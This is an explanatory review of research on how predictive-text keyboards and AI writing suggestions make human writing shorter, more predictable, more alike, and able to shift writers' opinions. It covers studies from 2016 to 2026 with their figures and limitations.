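# How predictive text and AI writing suggestions make human writing more predictable and more alike

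## Word suggestions on phones before 2020: how they work and what was known

Predictive text is a feature of phone keyboards and other writing software that suggests words as a person writes. The suggestions come from a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next, and the writer can accept one with a tap or ignore it. Engineers first built such systems for people with motor impairments and for poor typists. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reported that Android phones and iPhones both showed suggestions by default and that Gmail offered whole phrases. Writing assistants built on large language models have since begun suggesting full sentences and rewrites.

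For most of this history, developers judged suggestions by how much typing they saved. Researchers asked later whether suggestions also change what people write. The 2020 experiment tested this directly and found that people wrote shorter and more predictable image captions when a keyboard offered them words. Two smaller studies led up to that experiment, and both depend on how a keyboard chooses which words to suggest.

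### How a keyboard picks three words

Phone keyboards usually show three suggestions in a strip above the letters. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) described how Google's keyboard filled this strip. It shows completions of a word while someone is typing it, then candidates for the next word after they press the space bar.

Both kinds of candidate came from an n-gram model, which is essentially a large table of short word sequences and their probabilities. A 5-gram model uses the last four words as context. In its simplest form it estimates the probability of a word *w* after a context *c* by counting in a body of training text:

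P(*w* | *c*) = (number of times *c* is followed by *w*) / (number of times *c* occurs)

Real models adjust these counts for rare sequences, and they use a shorter context when the table has no match for the full one. The keyboard then shows the most probable next words. All this had to happen on the phone within about 20 milliseconds of a key press, so the models were small.

Google's engineers later tested a compact neural network in place of the table, and *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) gives an example of the result. After "I love you", the strip shows "and", "too" and "so much", with the most likely in the center. Someone writing "I love you too" can finish with one tap, but someone writing "I love you despite everything" has to start typing the next word. After the "d", the keyboard ranks only words that begin with that letter, though it also allows for typing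 errors. Each further letter shortens the list, and "despite" may appear after one letter or after four.

A phone keyboard saves the most taps by suggesting the words most people would write next, so the expected words become the easiest to enter. In his dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, Arnold (2020) connects this to a theory of communication in which speakers weigh what an expression will achieve against the effort of producing it. Suggestions reduce the effort of writing some expressions but not others, which gives writers a reason to favor the suggested ones.

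How strong that pull might be is hard to guess from the performance figures. On logged text from American users, the next word was among the neural network's three candidates 27 percent of the time, against 22 percent for the older table. In live use, people tapped only about 2.4 percent of the candidates they were shown. That low figure might suggest that the strip hardly matters, but a writer can read a word, not tap it, and still be swayed by it. Nor does a tap prove influence. Whoever taps "too" may have had "too" in mind all along, in which case the keyboard saved some effort and left the message as it was. (The feature has outlived these particular models: Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, still list next-word prediction among the keyboard's functions, now beside the phrase-completing Smart Compose.)

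### Why typing research missed the content

The standard way to test a keyboard was to show people a short phrase and ask them to copy it quickly and accurately. Because the words were chosen in advance, these tests could not show whether suggestions changed what people wrote. *Phrase Sets for Evaluating Text Entry Techniques* (MacKenzie and Soukoreff, 2003) provided 500 phrases for this purpose, including "have a good weekend" and "the back yard of our house". Researchers preferred copying to free writing because free writing has no original against which to count mistakes, and it mixes time spent thinking with time spent typing.

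Copying solves both problems by fixing every word in advance, but this also hides any effect a keyboard has on what people choose to write.

Vertanen and Kristensson (2014), in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, wrote that the usual experiment measures the speed and error rate of 6 to 20 participants as they copy sentences they are given. They called this copying task "firmly entrenched" and objected that people ordinarily compose their own text. They added that a keyboard with a language model will look better than it is if the model happens to suit the test phrases better than real messages. In their first experiment, 181 people copied sentences and also made up several kinds of messages, such as replies to a text or requests to a friend. Across their experiments, people invented messages readily and were only a little slower than when copying.

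This was an argument for free writing, but its aim was still to measure speed and errors more realistically. Few researchers adopted the practice. According to Arnold, every text-entry study at the 2019 CHI conference, the leading meeting on human-computer interaction, still told participants what to type. Arnold's review of earlier work found one hint of an effect on content. In a 2014 study by Green and colleagues, translators who received machine-generated phrases produced slightly more conventional translations, though the trend was weak.

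Gaines, Kristensson and Vertanen warn in *Enhancing the Composition Task in Text Entry Studies* that participants who compose their own messages may gravitate toward simple text made up of common words. Plain text in an experiment is therefore no evidence that the keyboard's suggestions influenced it. Only a comparison of writing with and without suggestions can show whether they make it plainer.

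### Phrases against single words

The first of the two earlier studies, *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016), began as a design project. The researchers built a keyboard that offered phrases as well as words. It suggested three words at a time and, under each one, showed up to five more words that were likely to follow. Tapping the same button repeatedly inserted the phrase one word at a time, so five taps could produce "it is a great place". The suggestions came from a 5-gram model trained on 213,670 Yelp restaurant reviews.

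Twenty students each wrote four restaurant reviews of at least 70 words, two with the previews visible and two with them hidden. They named the restaurants before they started, so the suggestions could not affect that choice. The two keyboards were otherwise identical. They generated single words in the same way, and repeated taps inserted the same text whether or not the preview was visible.

People with previews inserted 45 percent of their words by tapping suggestions, while people without them inserted 28 percent that way. Part of this gap may be because people without previews looked at the buttons less, rather than because of what was on them. When the word they went on to use was already on a button, they typed it by hand 44 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people with previews.

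In reviews written with previews, 63 percent of the words were among the keyboard's suggestions when the writer entered them, whether by tapping or typing, compared with 51 percent in reviews written without previews. Both keyboards used the same model, so greater attention to the suggestion buttons cannot by itself explain the difference. People chose different words when they could see how a suggested phrase continued.

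The students typed about 20 words per minute on both keyboards, because the time they saved on tapping went into reading the suggested phrases. Independent raters saw no difference in the quality of the writing. Eleven students preferred single-word suggestions and nine preferred phrases. Some liked getting ideas about what to say, while others found the phrases trite and felt pushed into less creative ways of thinking.

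The analysis covers 61 of the 80 reviews, written by only 16 people. It leaves out the other 19 because their writers had tapped in more than 95 percent of the text. Arnold later added that the effects are probably overestimates, because participants may have overused the previews out of curiosity or to please the experimenter.

### Suggestions with a slant

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Graphics Interface, 2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos tested in two steps whether the tone of suggested phrases also shapes a review.

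The researchers first tested whether an ordinary phrase keyboard already favored positive or negative wording. Online reviews are mostly favorable (the Yelp restaurant reviews averaged 3.59 stars out of 5), so they trained their model on equal numbers of reviews at each star level. They then simulated retyping existing reviews, stopped at various points, and had crowd workers compare a suggested phrase with the words the reviewer had written next. At the start of sentences, the workers judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases. The researchers could not fully explain why this bias remained after they balanced the training data, but they suggest one possible reason is that even angry reviews often open with something pleasant. They found no clear bias when they repeated the test with single words, the kind of suggestion most phones then showed.

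The second step was an experiment with 38 people, who wrote 152 reviews on their own phones. Each participant listed two above-average and two below-average experiences, gave each a star rating, and then wrote about all four. The keyboard favored positive phrases for half the reviews and negative phrases for the other half. At each point, the program generated 400 candidate phrases and replaced the most likely ones with more positive or more negative alternatives. Each replacement had to be at least 36 percent as likely as the original, because people in pilot tests ignored phrases that seemed irrelevant. The instructions called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as directions about what to write.

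Annotators who did not write the reviews then scored every sentence from 0 to 2, separately for positive and negative content. Reviews written with positively slanted suggestions averaged 1.22 for positive content, against 0.98 with negatively slanted ones. That difference is about three-quarters of the increase associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating, a sizable effect for suggestions that writers could ignore. Negative content did not differ significantly.

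The tone of the suggestions may explain the missing effect on negative content. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the positively slanted phrases averaged 0.23 and the negatively slanted ones 0.07, so even the "negative" keyboard was slightly positive. The positive keyboard was statistically indistinguishable in tone from the unslanted model. Arnold and colleagues had therefore compared something close to a normal phrase keyboard with a less positive version of it. The effect of clearly negative suggestions remained unknown.

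Other reasons for caution are that some participants listed no place they rated below four stars, and that a survey after each review asked about the tone of the shortcuts, which may have revealed the study's purpose. Few participants seem to have objected to the slant, though one remarked that "at times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing". Overall, participants commented more favorably on the positive keyboard.

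Neither study compared suggestions with no suggestions. Both keyboards in the 2016 experiment offered words, and both in the 2018 experiment offered phrases. Phrases evidently influenced people more than single words did, and cheerful phrases produced more positive reviews than less cheerful ones. But as Arnold and colleagues pointed out in 2020, single words might still have had no more influence on content than no suggestions. That mattered because most phone users saw single-word suggestions every day.

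### Predictability, opinion and similarity

"Suggestions change what people write" can mean three different things, and researchers need a different comparison to detect each.

A single text becomes more predictable when more of its words are ones a language model would have ranked among the most likely next words. For example, a diner writes "the soup was good" instead of "the soup tasted of smoke". Researchers detect this by comparing the text with a model's rankings.

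Suggestions can also change the opinion a writer reports. For example, someone with no firm view on banning cars from a city center might write about it with suggestions that praise the ban, and afterwards report being in favor. The evidence for this attitude shift is a difference between the opinions reported by people who wrote with suggestions and those reported by people who wrote without them.

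Finally, texts by different people can become more alike, which is called homogenization. For example, two diners who had quite different evenings might both write "great food and friendly staff". Homogenization can be detected only by comparing reviews with one another.

Each of these can happen without the others. If a hundred people write about different subjects and each accepts the most expected words for their subject, every text becomes more predictable, but the texts may be no more alike than before. A system that offered everyone the same odd metaphor would make their texts more alike and less predictable. An argument in a suggestion might persuade a writer who accepts none of its words, and the text would not reveal this. In the 2018 reviews, wording changed without a measurable change of opinion. After writing, participants rated their restaurants 0.27 stars higher than before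 with the positive slant and 0.1 stars higher with the negative one, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

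## The 2020 caption experiment: shorter and more predictable text

Arnold and colleagues had the same people write with and without single-word suggestions to find out whether the suggestions affect content. They presented the results at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in March 2020. Participants captioned photographs, mostly of outdoor activities and familiar scenes such as a bus on a street. A photograph limits what people write about, but they can still choose whether to call someone "a man" or "a baseball player".

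The researchers recruited 111 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They paid each person $5 and promised another 50 cents for the most specific and accurate captions. They excluded two people who wrote captions as bare as "people flying kites". The other 109 wrote 12 captions each, for a total of 1,308.

Participants used their own touchscreen devices and wrote four captions on each of three keyboards. One keyboard always showed three suggested words, and another never showed any. The third showed suggestions only when the language model gave at least one of them a high probability, with the cutoff set so that suggestions would appear about half the time. Gmail's Smart Compose also shows a suggestion only when it has a likely continuation. The order of the keyboards varied between participants, and every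 photograph received captions written on all three.

The model was trained on captions of similar photographs but had no access to the photograph on the screen, so someone captioning a train and someone captioning a surfer saw the same first three suggested words.

### Scoring the finished text

Arnold and colleagues scored the finished captions rather than counting taps on suggestions, because one of the keyboards showed no suggestions to tap. At the start of each word, they checked which three words the keyboard would have offered. If the writer's next word was among them, it counted as predictable, even if the writer had typed every letter with the suggestions hidden. A word that would have appeared only after its first letter was typed counted as unpredictable.

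The researchers corrected typing errors before scoring the captions. A misspelled "train" would otherwise count as unpredictable, and people made more such errors without suggestions, so leaving the errors in would have exaggerated the effect of suggestions.

Two captions of the same photograph show how the score works. According to Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write*, a news article from the university's engineering school, one participant wrote without suggestions about "an old brown train pulling away from a small train station" that stood "by a baby blue building". Another saw suggestions and wrote "a train pulling into a quaint train station". The first caption has 16 words, 7 of them predictable, and the second has 8 words, 5 of them predictable:

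7 / 16 = 44 percent

5 / 8 = 62.5 percent

The shorter caption has two fewer predictable words than the longer one, but its percentage is higher because it also has six fewer unpredictable words. The researchers counted predictable and unpredictable words separately because a percentage alone would not show this. They chose this pair to illustrate different levels of predictability, and the gap between the captions is about three times the average effect of suggestions.

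### Fewer unexpected words

The table gives the average per caption, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | No suggestions | Always on | Only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 14.6 (13.8–15.5) | 13.9 (13.1–14.7) | 13.4 (12.7–14.1) |
| Unpredictable words | 6.69 (6.14–7.29) | 5.55 (5.03–6.12) | 5.83 (5.37–6.34) |
| Predictable words | 7.93 (7.54–8.34) | 8.31 (7.85–8.79) | 7.53 (7.17–7.90) |
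| Share predictable | 55% (54–57) | 61% (59–63) | 57% (56–59) |

Some of these ranges overlap, partly because some people write longer captions than others. Since everyone used all three keyboards, the estimated differences between keyboards are more precise than the averages. Compared with captions written without suggestions, captions contained 1.14 fewer unpredictable words when suggestions were always on (interval 0.68 to 1.60) and 0.86 fewer when only confident suggestions appeared (0.46 to 1.27).

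The change in predictable words is much less certain. Captions written with suggestions always on had 0.38 more predictable words, but the interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.77, so the true difference could be zero. With the confident-only keyboard, people used slightly fewer predictable words than with no suggestions. Arnold and colleagues had named the number of predictable words as their primary measure, but their clearest finding was that people used fewer unexpected words, which is the main sense in which the captions were "more predictable".

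(The paper's text puts the share of predictable words 4 percentage points higher with confident suggestions than with none. Its own figure gives 2 points for that comparison, and 4 for the gap between the two keyboards that showed suggestions.)

Some of the missing words were adjectives. With suggestions always on, people used about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption, and about half of the loss was in color words such as "brown". With the confident-only keyboard, it was unclear whether people used fewer adjectives, but they used 0.43 fewer nouns per caption. These analyses are exploratory because the researchers first noticed that colors were missing from some predictable captions and then counted adjectives in the same data. The pattern needs to be tested on new captions.

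### Errors, speed and preference

Suggestions also helped people avoid typing errors. Of the 124 captions submitted with a typing error, 73 came from the keyboard without suggestions, 27 from the one that showed only high-confidence suggestions, and 24 from the one that always showed suggestions.

Slower typists gained the most speed. Arnold and colleagues divided each person's speed with suggestions by their speed without them, and fitted a straight line:

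speed ratio = *a* × (speed without suggestions) + *b*

The interval for *b* was 1.35 to 1.66 and for *a* was −0.29 to −0.14, with speed in characters per second. At the midpoints, someone who normally types one character per second would write about 29 percent faster with suggestions, and the gain would disappear at about 2.3 characters per second. Some of the fastest typists wrote more slowly with suggestions, but there were too few to support a general claim.

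Part of this slope may come from chance. The analysis uses each person's speed without suggestions both to measure how fast they type and to calculate how much suggestions helped them. A person who happened to write those four captions slowly would therefore look like a slow typist and also like someone whom suggestions helped a lot.

Writers strongly preferred having suggestions. At the end, each person chose the most helpful keyboard for accuracy, for specificity and for speed. The always-on keyboard received 206 votes, the confident-only keyboard 101, and the keyboard without suggestions 20. At most 20 participants, fewer than one in five, chose the keyboard without suggestions as best for specificity, yet people used the most unpredictable words and the most color words on that keyboard. They also rated writing without suggestions about one point higher on seven-point scales of mental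 and physical effort.

### Skipping and substituting

People wrote their longest captions on the keyboard without suggestions, where they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to save effort, they would have written their shortest captions there, since captions from the other keyboards show that shorter descriptions of the same photographs were possible and acceptable. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the suggested words themselves must have influenced the writing, and they propose two ways this could happen.

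A suggestion may lead a writer to skip a word. Suppose someone means to write that a player is swinging a racket "on a green tennis court". After "a", the keyboard offers "tennis", and the writer taps it and leaves out "green". A suggestion may also lead a writer to substitute a more common word, such as "man" for "hitter". Skipping a word shortens the caption, while substitution usually doesn't change its length. Both reduce the number of unpredictable words, which fits the experiment's clearest result.

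To see how often skipping could occur, the researchers searched the 436 captions written without suggestions for places where the keyboard would have offered the word after next, such as "tennis" when the next word was "green". They found 488 such places, in 69 percent of the captions. The words that could have been skipped included "red", "white" and "small", but also predictable words such as "a" and "is". Skipping would therefore remove some predictable words while substitution added others, which would explain why their number did not clearly rise.

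This analysis is also exploratory, and it counts opportunities to skip a word rather than words actually skipped. The confident-only keyboard would have created only 228 of these opportunities, about 0.5 per caption, yet captions written on it were 1.26 words shorter than captions written without suggestions. Even if writers had skipped a word at every opportunity, that would explain less than half of the difference. Substitution could account for some of the rest when one word replaces two, such as "man" for "baseball player". Arnold and colleagues also point to research showing that new items on a screen capture attention, so a suggestion that appears suddenly in an empty bar might disrupt more of a planned sentence than one in a bar that is always full. They did not test this, and they say that further work must show whether skipping and substitution are enough to explain the results.

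### How far the result reaches

The keyboard in the experiment predicted words unusually well. Its first suggestion alone matched the next word 46 percent of the time in similar captions, while any of the three suggestions from Google's neural model matched it 27 percent of the time in ordinary typing. Arnold and colleagues accept that their suggestions were "very strongly adapted" to captions, and they do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same kind or size. They describe their keyboard as a glimpse of the future, because commercial systems were gaining access to more context and would make better predictions. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment, but the loss of one word per caption is a poor estimate of the effect of phones in 2020.

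The keyboard also lacked autocorrect, and people could fix an earlier word only by deleting everything after it. This may have made suggestions more attractive, since tapping a whole word avoids typing errors. It may also have kept people looking at the text they had just typed instead of the suggestions. The researchers mention both possibilities but cannot say which mattered more.

Participants may also have felt they were supposed to use suggestions. Before each set of captions, they practiced by copying a sentence, and the software encouraged anyone who used no suggestions to repeat the exercise, which happened to 48 people. Arnold and colleagues reply that they were studying the effects of using suggestions, not how often people use them. This only partly answers the objection, because the averages cover everything people wrote while suggestions were available, so any encouragement to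 use them more would probably have made the effect look larger.

Nearly all the captions were single sentences, written by paid workers who were told to be specific, accurate and concise. The researchers expect similar results for other descriptions of concrete things, such as product reviews or property listings. They do not extend the claim to persuasion, explanations of ideas or longer descriptions. They add that people wrote only four captions with each keyboard, which gave them little time to get used to it, and that the effect might grow as writers came to trust the suggestions.

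The researchers say they planned the overall approach to the analysis but refined and simplified it after seeing the first results, which already showed clear effects on content. They also published their data and code. The loss of unpredictable words is large compared with its margin of error, so a modest change in method would probably not remove it. Such a change could more easily remove the shortening found when suggestions were always on, because the interval for that effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 words.

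Arnold and colleagues compared each caption only with the model's suggestions, so the study did not measure whether different people's captions became more alike. The captions would allow that comparison, since about 36 people captioned each photograph on each keyboard.

### Later experiments with words and short phrases

Later experiments have not found that suggestions make text shorter. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, asked 156 people to write four emails each on a computer, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases on the screen. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early large language model that the researchers had trained further on business emails. Emails averaged 44.0 words without suggestions and 44.6, 48.0 and 47.2 words with one, three and six, but these differences were not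 statistically significant.

The wording did seem to become more standard. In birthday emails, four-word sequences from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions, while sequences containing "lovely", as in "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without them. Buschek and colleagues found these examples by ranking phrases by how much their frequency differed with and without suggestions, so these are the most extreme cases. They say the examples are specific to their study and only illustrate how suggestions might replace other wordings. They did not calculate a predictability score like the one in the 2020 experiment.

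Non-native English speakers took more of their text from the suggestions, an average of 21 words per email compared with 14 for native speakers. If suggestions do lead people to use more stock phrases, those writing in a second language may be more exposed to this effect.

Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, had 18 people write birthday greetings and vacation texts on a phone. The texts were longer when people had suggestions of 8 to 12 words than when they typed unaided. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because accepting a phrase adds a whole clause in one tap, whereas a single-word suggestion can replace a longer description.

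*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) measured variety within each text by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the number of words. The score was 0.928 with sentence suggestions and 0.944 without them. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 1.6 fewer distinct pairs per 100 words. The measure detects repetition rather than predictability, since a text can consist of very common phrases without repeating any of them.

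*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference, is the closest later test of single-word suggestions on a phone. The researchers gave people the opening words of seven short stories and asked them to continue on a phone-style keyboard. Of the 414 people in the analysis, 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from a larger language model, Llama 2, which the researchers instructed to steer each story toward or away from a stereotype, for example by making a detective's partner a man or a woman.

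Stories written with suggestions were slightly longer, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Baumler and Daumé note that this differs from the 2020 result and that they required at least 100 characters per story. This minimum could hide a shortening effect because it rules out the shortest texts.

Single suggested words changed the plot of some stories. Without suggestions, people made the detective's partner a man 6.4 times as often as a woman. When the keyboard suggested a woman, the ratio fell to 1.4. When it suggested a man, the ratio rose to 10.3, but the increase was not statistically significant. The other stories in which writers chose a character's gender followed a similar pattern, and suggestions that matched the stereotype never had a clear effect. One likely reason is that most people already wrote the stereotypical version, which left little room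 for an increase. The group without suggestions was also small.

People also resisted the less expected suggestions, accepting words that made the partner a woman less often than words that made the partner a man. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested women and men equally often, only about a quarter of the stories would have female partners. How much a suggested word influences writers therefore depends on what they were inclined to write anyway, which a predictability score does not measure.

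Some keyboard research still judges suggestions by efficiency. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) found that simulated typists reached 39.9 words per minute when the suggestion ranking favored long words, and 36.3 when it favored short ones. On a real phone, changing the ranking would also change which words are easiest to enter, and the effect on what people write is unknown.

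No arXiv preprint appears to replicate the caption experiment on a current phone keyboard, so the size of the effect on today's phones remains unknown. A replication would have to include autocorrect and the newer language models that, as Baumler and Daumé note, major companies have begun to use for predictive text.

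## From 2023: suggestions that shift opinions and cultural style

In the 2018 restaurant study, the tone of suggested phrases changed people's reviews without measurably changing their opinions of the restaurants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, in which the suggestions argued for one side of a question. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply, in at least five sentences, to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which was prompted to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491 people).

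When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the program requested a continuation and revealed it letter by letter. Pressing the tab key accepted one word at a time. The researchers slanted the suggestions by placing a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). In early trials this was not enough, because when people argued strongly for the other side, the model continued their argument. So the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

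### Effects on the posts and on opinions

A separate group of 500 people labeled the opinion in each sentence. The writers also answered a survey after finishing their posts.

| | No suggestions | Model in favor | Model against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing social media is good | 28% | 45% | 18% |
| Sentences arguing social media is bad | 36% | 25% | 53% |
| Writers who later called it good for society | 35% | 45% | 26% |
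| Writers who later said it was not | 33% | 25% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues write that people with the favorable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" than the control group to argue that social media is good. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a favorable sentence in each group:

(45 / 55) / (28 / 72) = 2.1

The small gap from 2.04 is what rounded percentages would produce. In plain shares, favorable sentences were about 1.6 times as common. With the critical assistant, the odds of a critical sentence doubled, while the share of such sentences rose by about half. (The paper's text puts the control group's critical sentences at 38 percent, but its figure shows 36, which fits the reported ratio.)

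Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, wrote another 25 percent partly with the model's suggestions, and accepted 11.5 percent whole. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

Some people may still have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but haste can't explain the whole effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), each assistant moved the average sentence about 0.29 toward its side. The difference was 0.38 among people who finished within 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. These figures don't show that slowing down protects a writer, because people set their own pace and accepting suggestions itself makes writing faster.

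The effect on survey answers was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the posts. Even so, 45 percent of people who had written with the favorable assistant called social media good for society, against 35 percent of those who wrote unaided.

Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose own view the model contradicted, 52 percent agreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and only 30 percent disagreed. These figures rely on people's recollections of what they thought beforehand. The researchers asked for these only at the end because they worried that stating a view first would commit people to it, but by then the assistants had slightly shifted the recollections too.

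### Why the suggestions might persuade

Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that the suggestions may have informed people of benefits or harms they hadn't thought of. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because they would expect good arguments to persuade people gradually, but the slant was present from the first sentence and stayed about the same size. This is fairly weak evidence, since an argument can also persuade someone at once.

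People may instead have deferred to the assistant as they would to a well-informed colleague. Two-thirds of those it contradicted called it knowledgeable, but their comments showed no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

Jakesch and colleagues cautiously favor a behavioral explanation. A suggestion interrupts writers, who stop to consider the view it expresses and perhaps write it down. According to self-perception theory in psychology, people without firm attitudes infer their opinions partly from what they have just done. As support, the researchers point out that the model strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with the suggestions also accepted more of them, so this pattern could arise without any persuasion.

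The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one topic, which they chose because few people had firm views on it, and used a model with an unusually strong slant. They also measured opinions only once, soon after the writing.

### The 2026 experiments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed several of these gaps in two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits the freedom to choose a flattering analysis later. Four of the six authors had worked on the 2023 study, so the new work extends the finding but is not an independent replication.

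*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the designs of both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote unaided, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favoring the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided.

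The suggestions also shifted opinions more than the list did, which suggests that new information doesn't explain the whole effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may have skimmed the list but read the suggestions, which appeared where they were already looking.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted no suggestions. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups the researchers assigned. But this self-selection probably made the shift look smaller, because people who disagreed with the model in the 2023 study accepted fewer suggestions and were therefore likely overrepresented in this group. The result also doesn't rule out the behavioral explanation, since a writer can take up a suggested argument in different words.

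To account for prior opinions in the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task. They then assigned them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw the suggestions shifted toward the positions the suggestions favored, while the control group's views did not shift.

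Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected a warning to help. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

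Awareness of bias can matter in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds, and the model persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. Writing suggestions could work differently because people finishing a sentence may not think of the next phrase as an argument, whereas people in a debate know that the other side is trying to persuade them and can discount what it says. No experiment here compares the two settings directly.

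The 2026 experiments do not establish why people's attitudes shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may infer their attitudes from what they wrote, adjust them to avoid contradicting it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. It is also unknown how long the shift lasts. In both experiments, as in 2023, the researchers chose the slant of the suggestions.

### Cultural habits without an instructed slant

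A model's suggestions can lean toward some content even when no one has instructed it to do so. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024, for the CHI 2025 conference) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed only to complete text on the given topic.

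The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. For the Indian writers, the first celebrity it suggested was never the one they ended up writing about, and was Western in all but one case. Its suggestions adapted once a writer had typed enough Indian context.

Suggestions supplied about 53 percent of the Indian writers' text and 42 percent of the Americans'. To compare the essays, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its content and style, called an embedding. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists *a* and *b*:

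similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The average similarity score between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The researchers' significance test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but the essays come from only 118 people and each appears in dozens of pairs, so the test understates the uncertainty.

A similarity score doesn't show which group changed, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. With suggestions, Indian writers moved toward the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved toward the Indians' by 0.12. This is consistent with a Western bias in the model, but the Indian writers also took more of their text from its suggestions. The researchers accept that this heavier use could explain some of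 the effect, and argue that it is itself a cultural difference worth studying.

They also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent on unassisted essays to 83.5 percent on assisted ones. For the emails, which mention no foods or festivals, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of what distinguished the Indian emails from the American ones. Corrected grammar does not seem to be the reason, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. However, there were only 118 emails.

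For example, one person writing about the festival of Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had the suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

Evidence that the suggestions changed which subjects people chose is much weaker. Among essays by Indian writers, Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 unassisted essays and 16 of 36 assisted ones. Christmas appeared in 3 of the unassisted essays and 5 of the assisted ones. With samples this small, chance could easily produce such differences. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask about attitudes, so their results don't show whether the suggestions changed what people believed.

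### Essays that take no side

Using a model might also make writers less likely to take a position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were 68.9 percent more common among heavy users of a language model than among people who wrote without one. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

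The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Afterward, the researchers classified 28 of the 55 as light users, mostly people who reported that the model had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and the other 27 as heavy users. The 68.9 percent figure comes from comparing those 27 with the control group. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem, though it would also dilute any effect of heavy use.

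GPT-4o judged which essays were neutral. Participants answered questionnaires about writing and AI, not about money, so it is unknown whether the neutral essays misrepresented their writers' views. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the results.

In another part of the work, Abdulhai and colleagues had three companies' models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Every essay received the same treatment, which removes the problem of self-selection. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in varied directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. The researchers' reading of examples suggests that this direction was toward supporting the cars.

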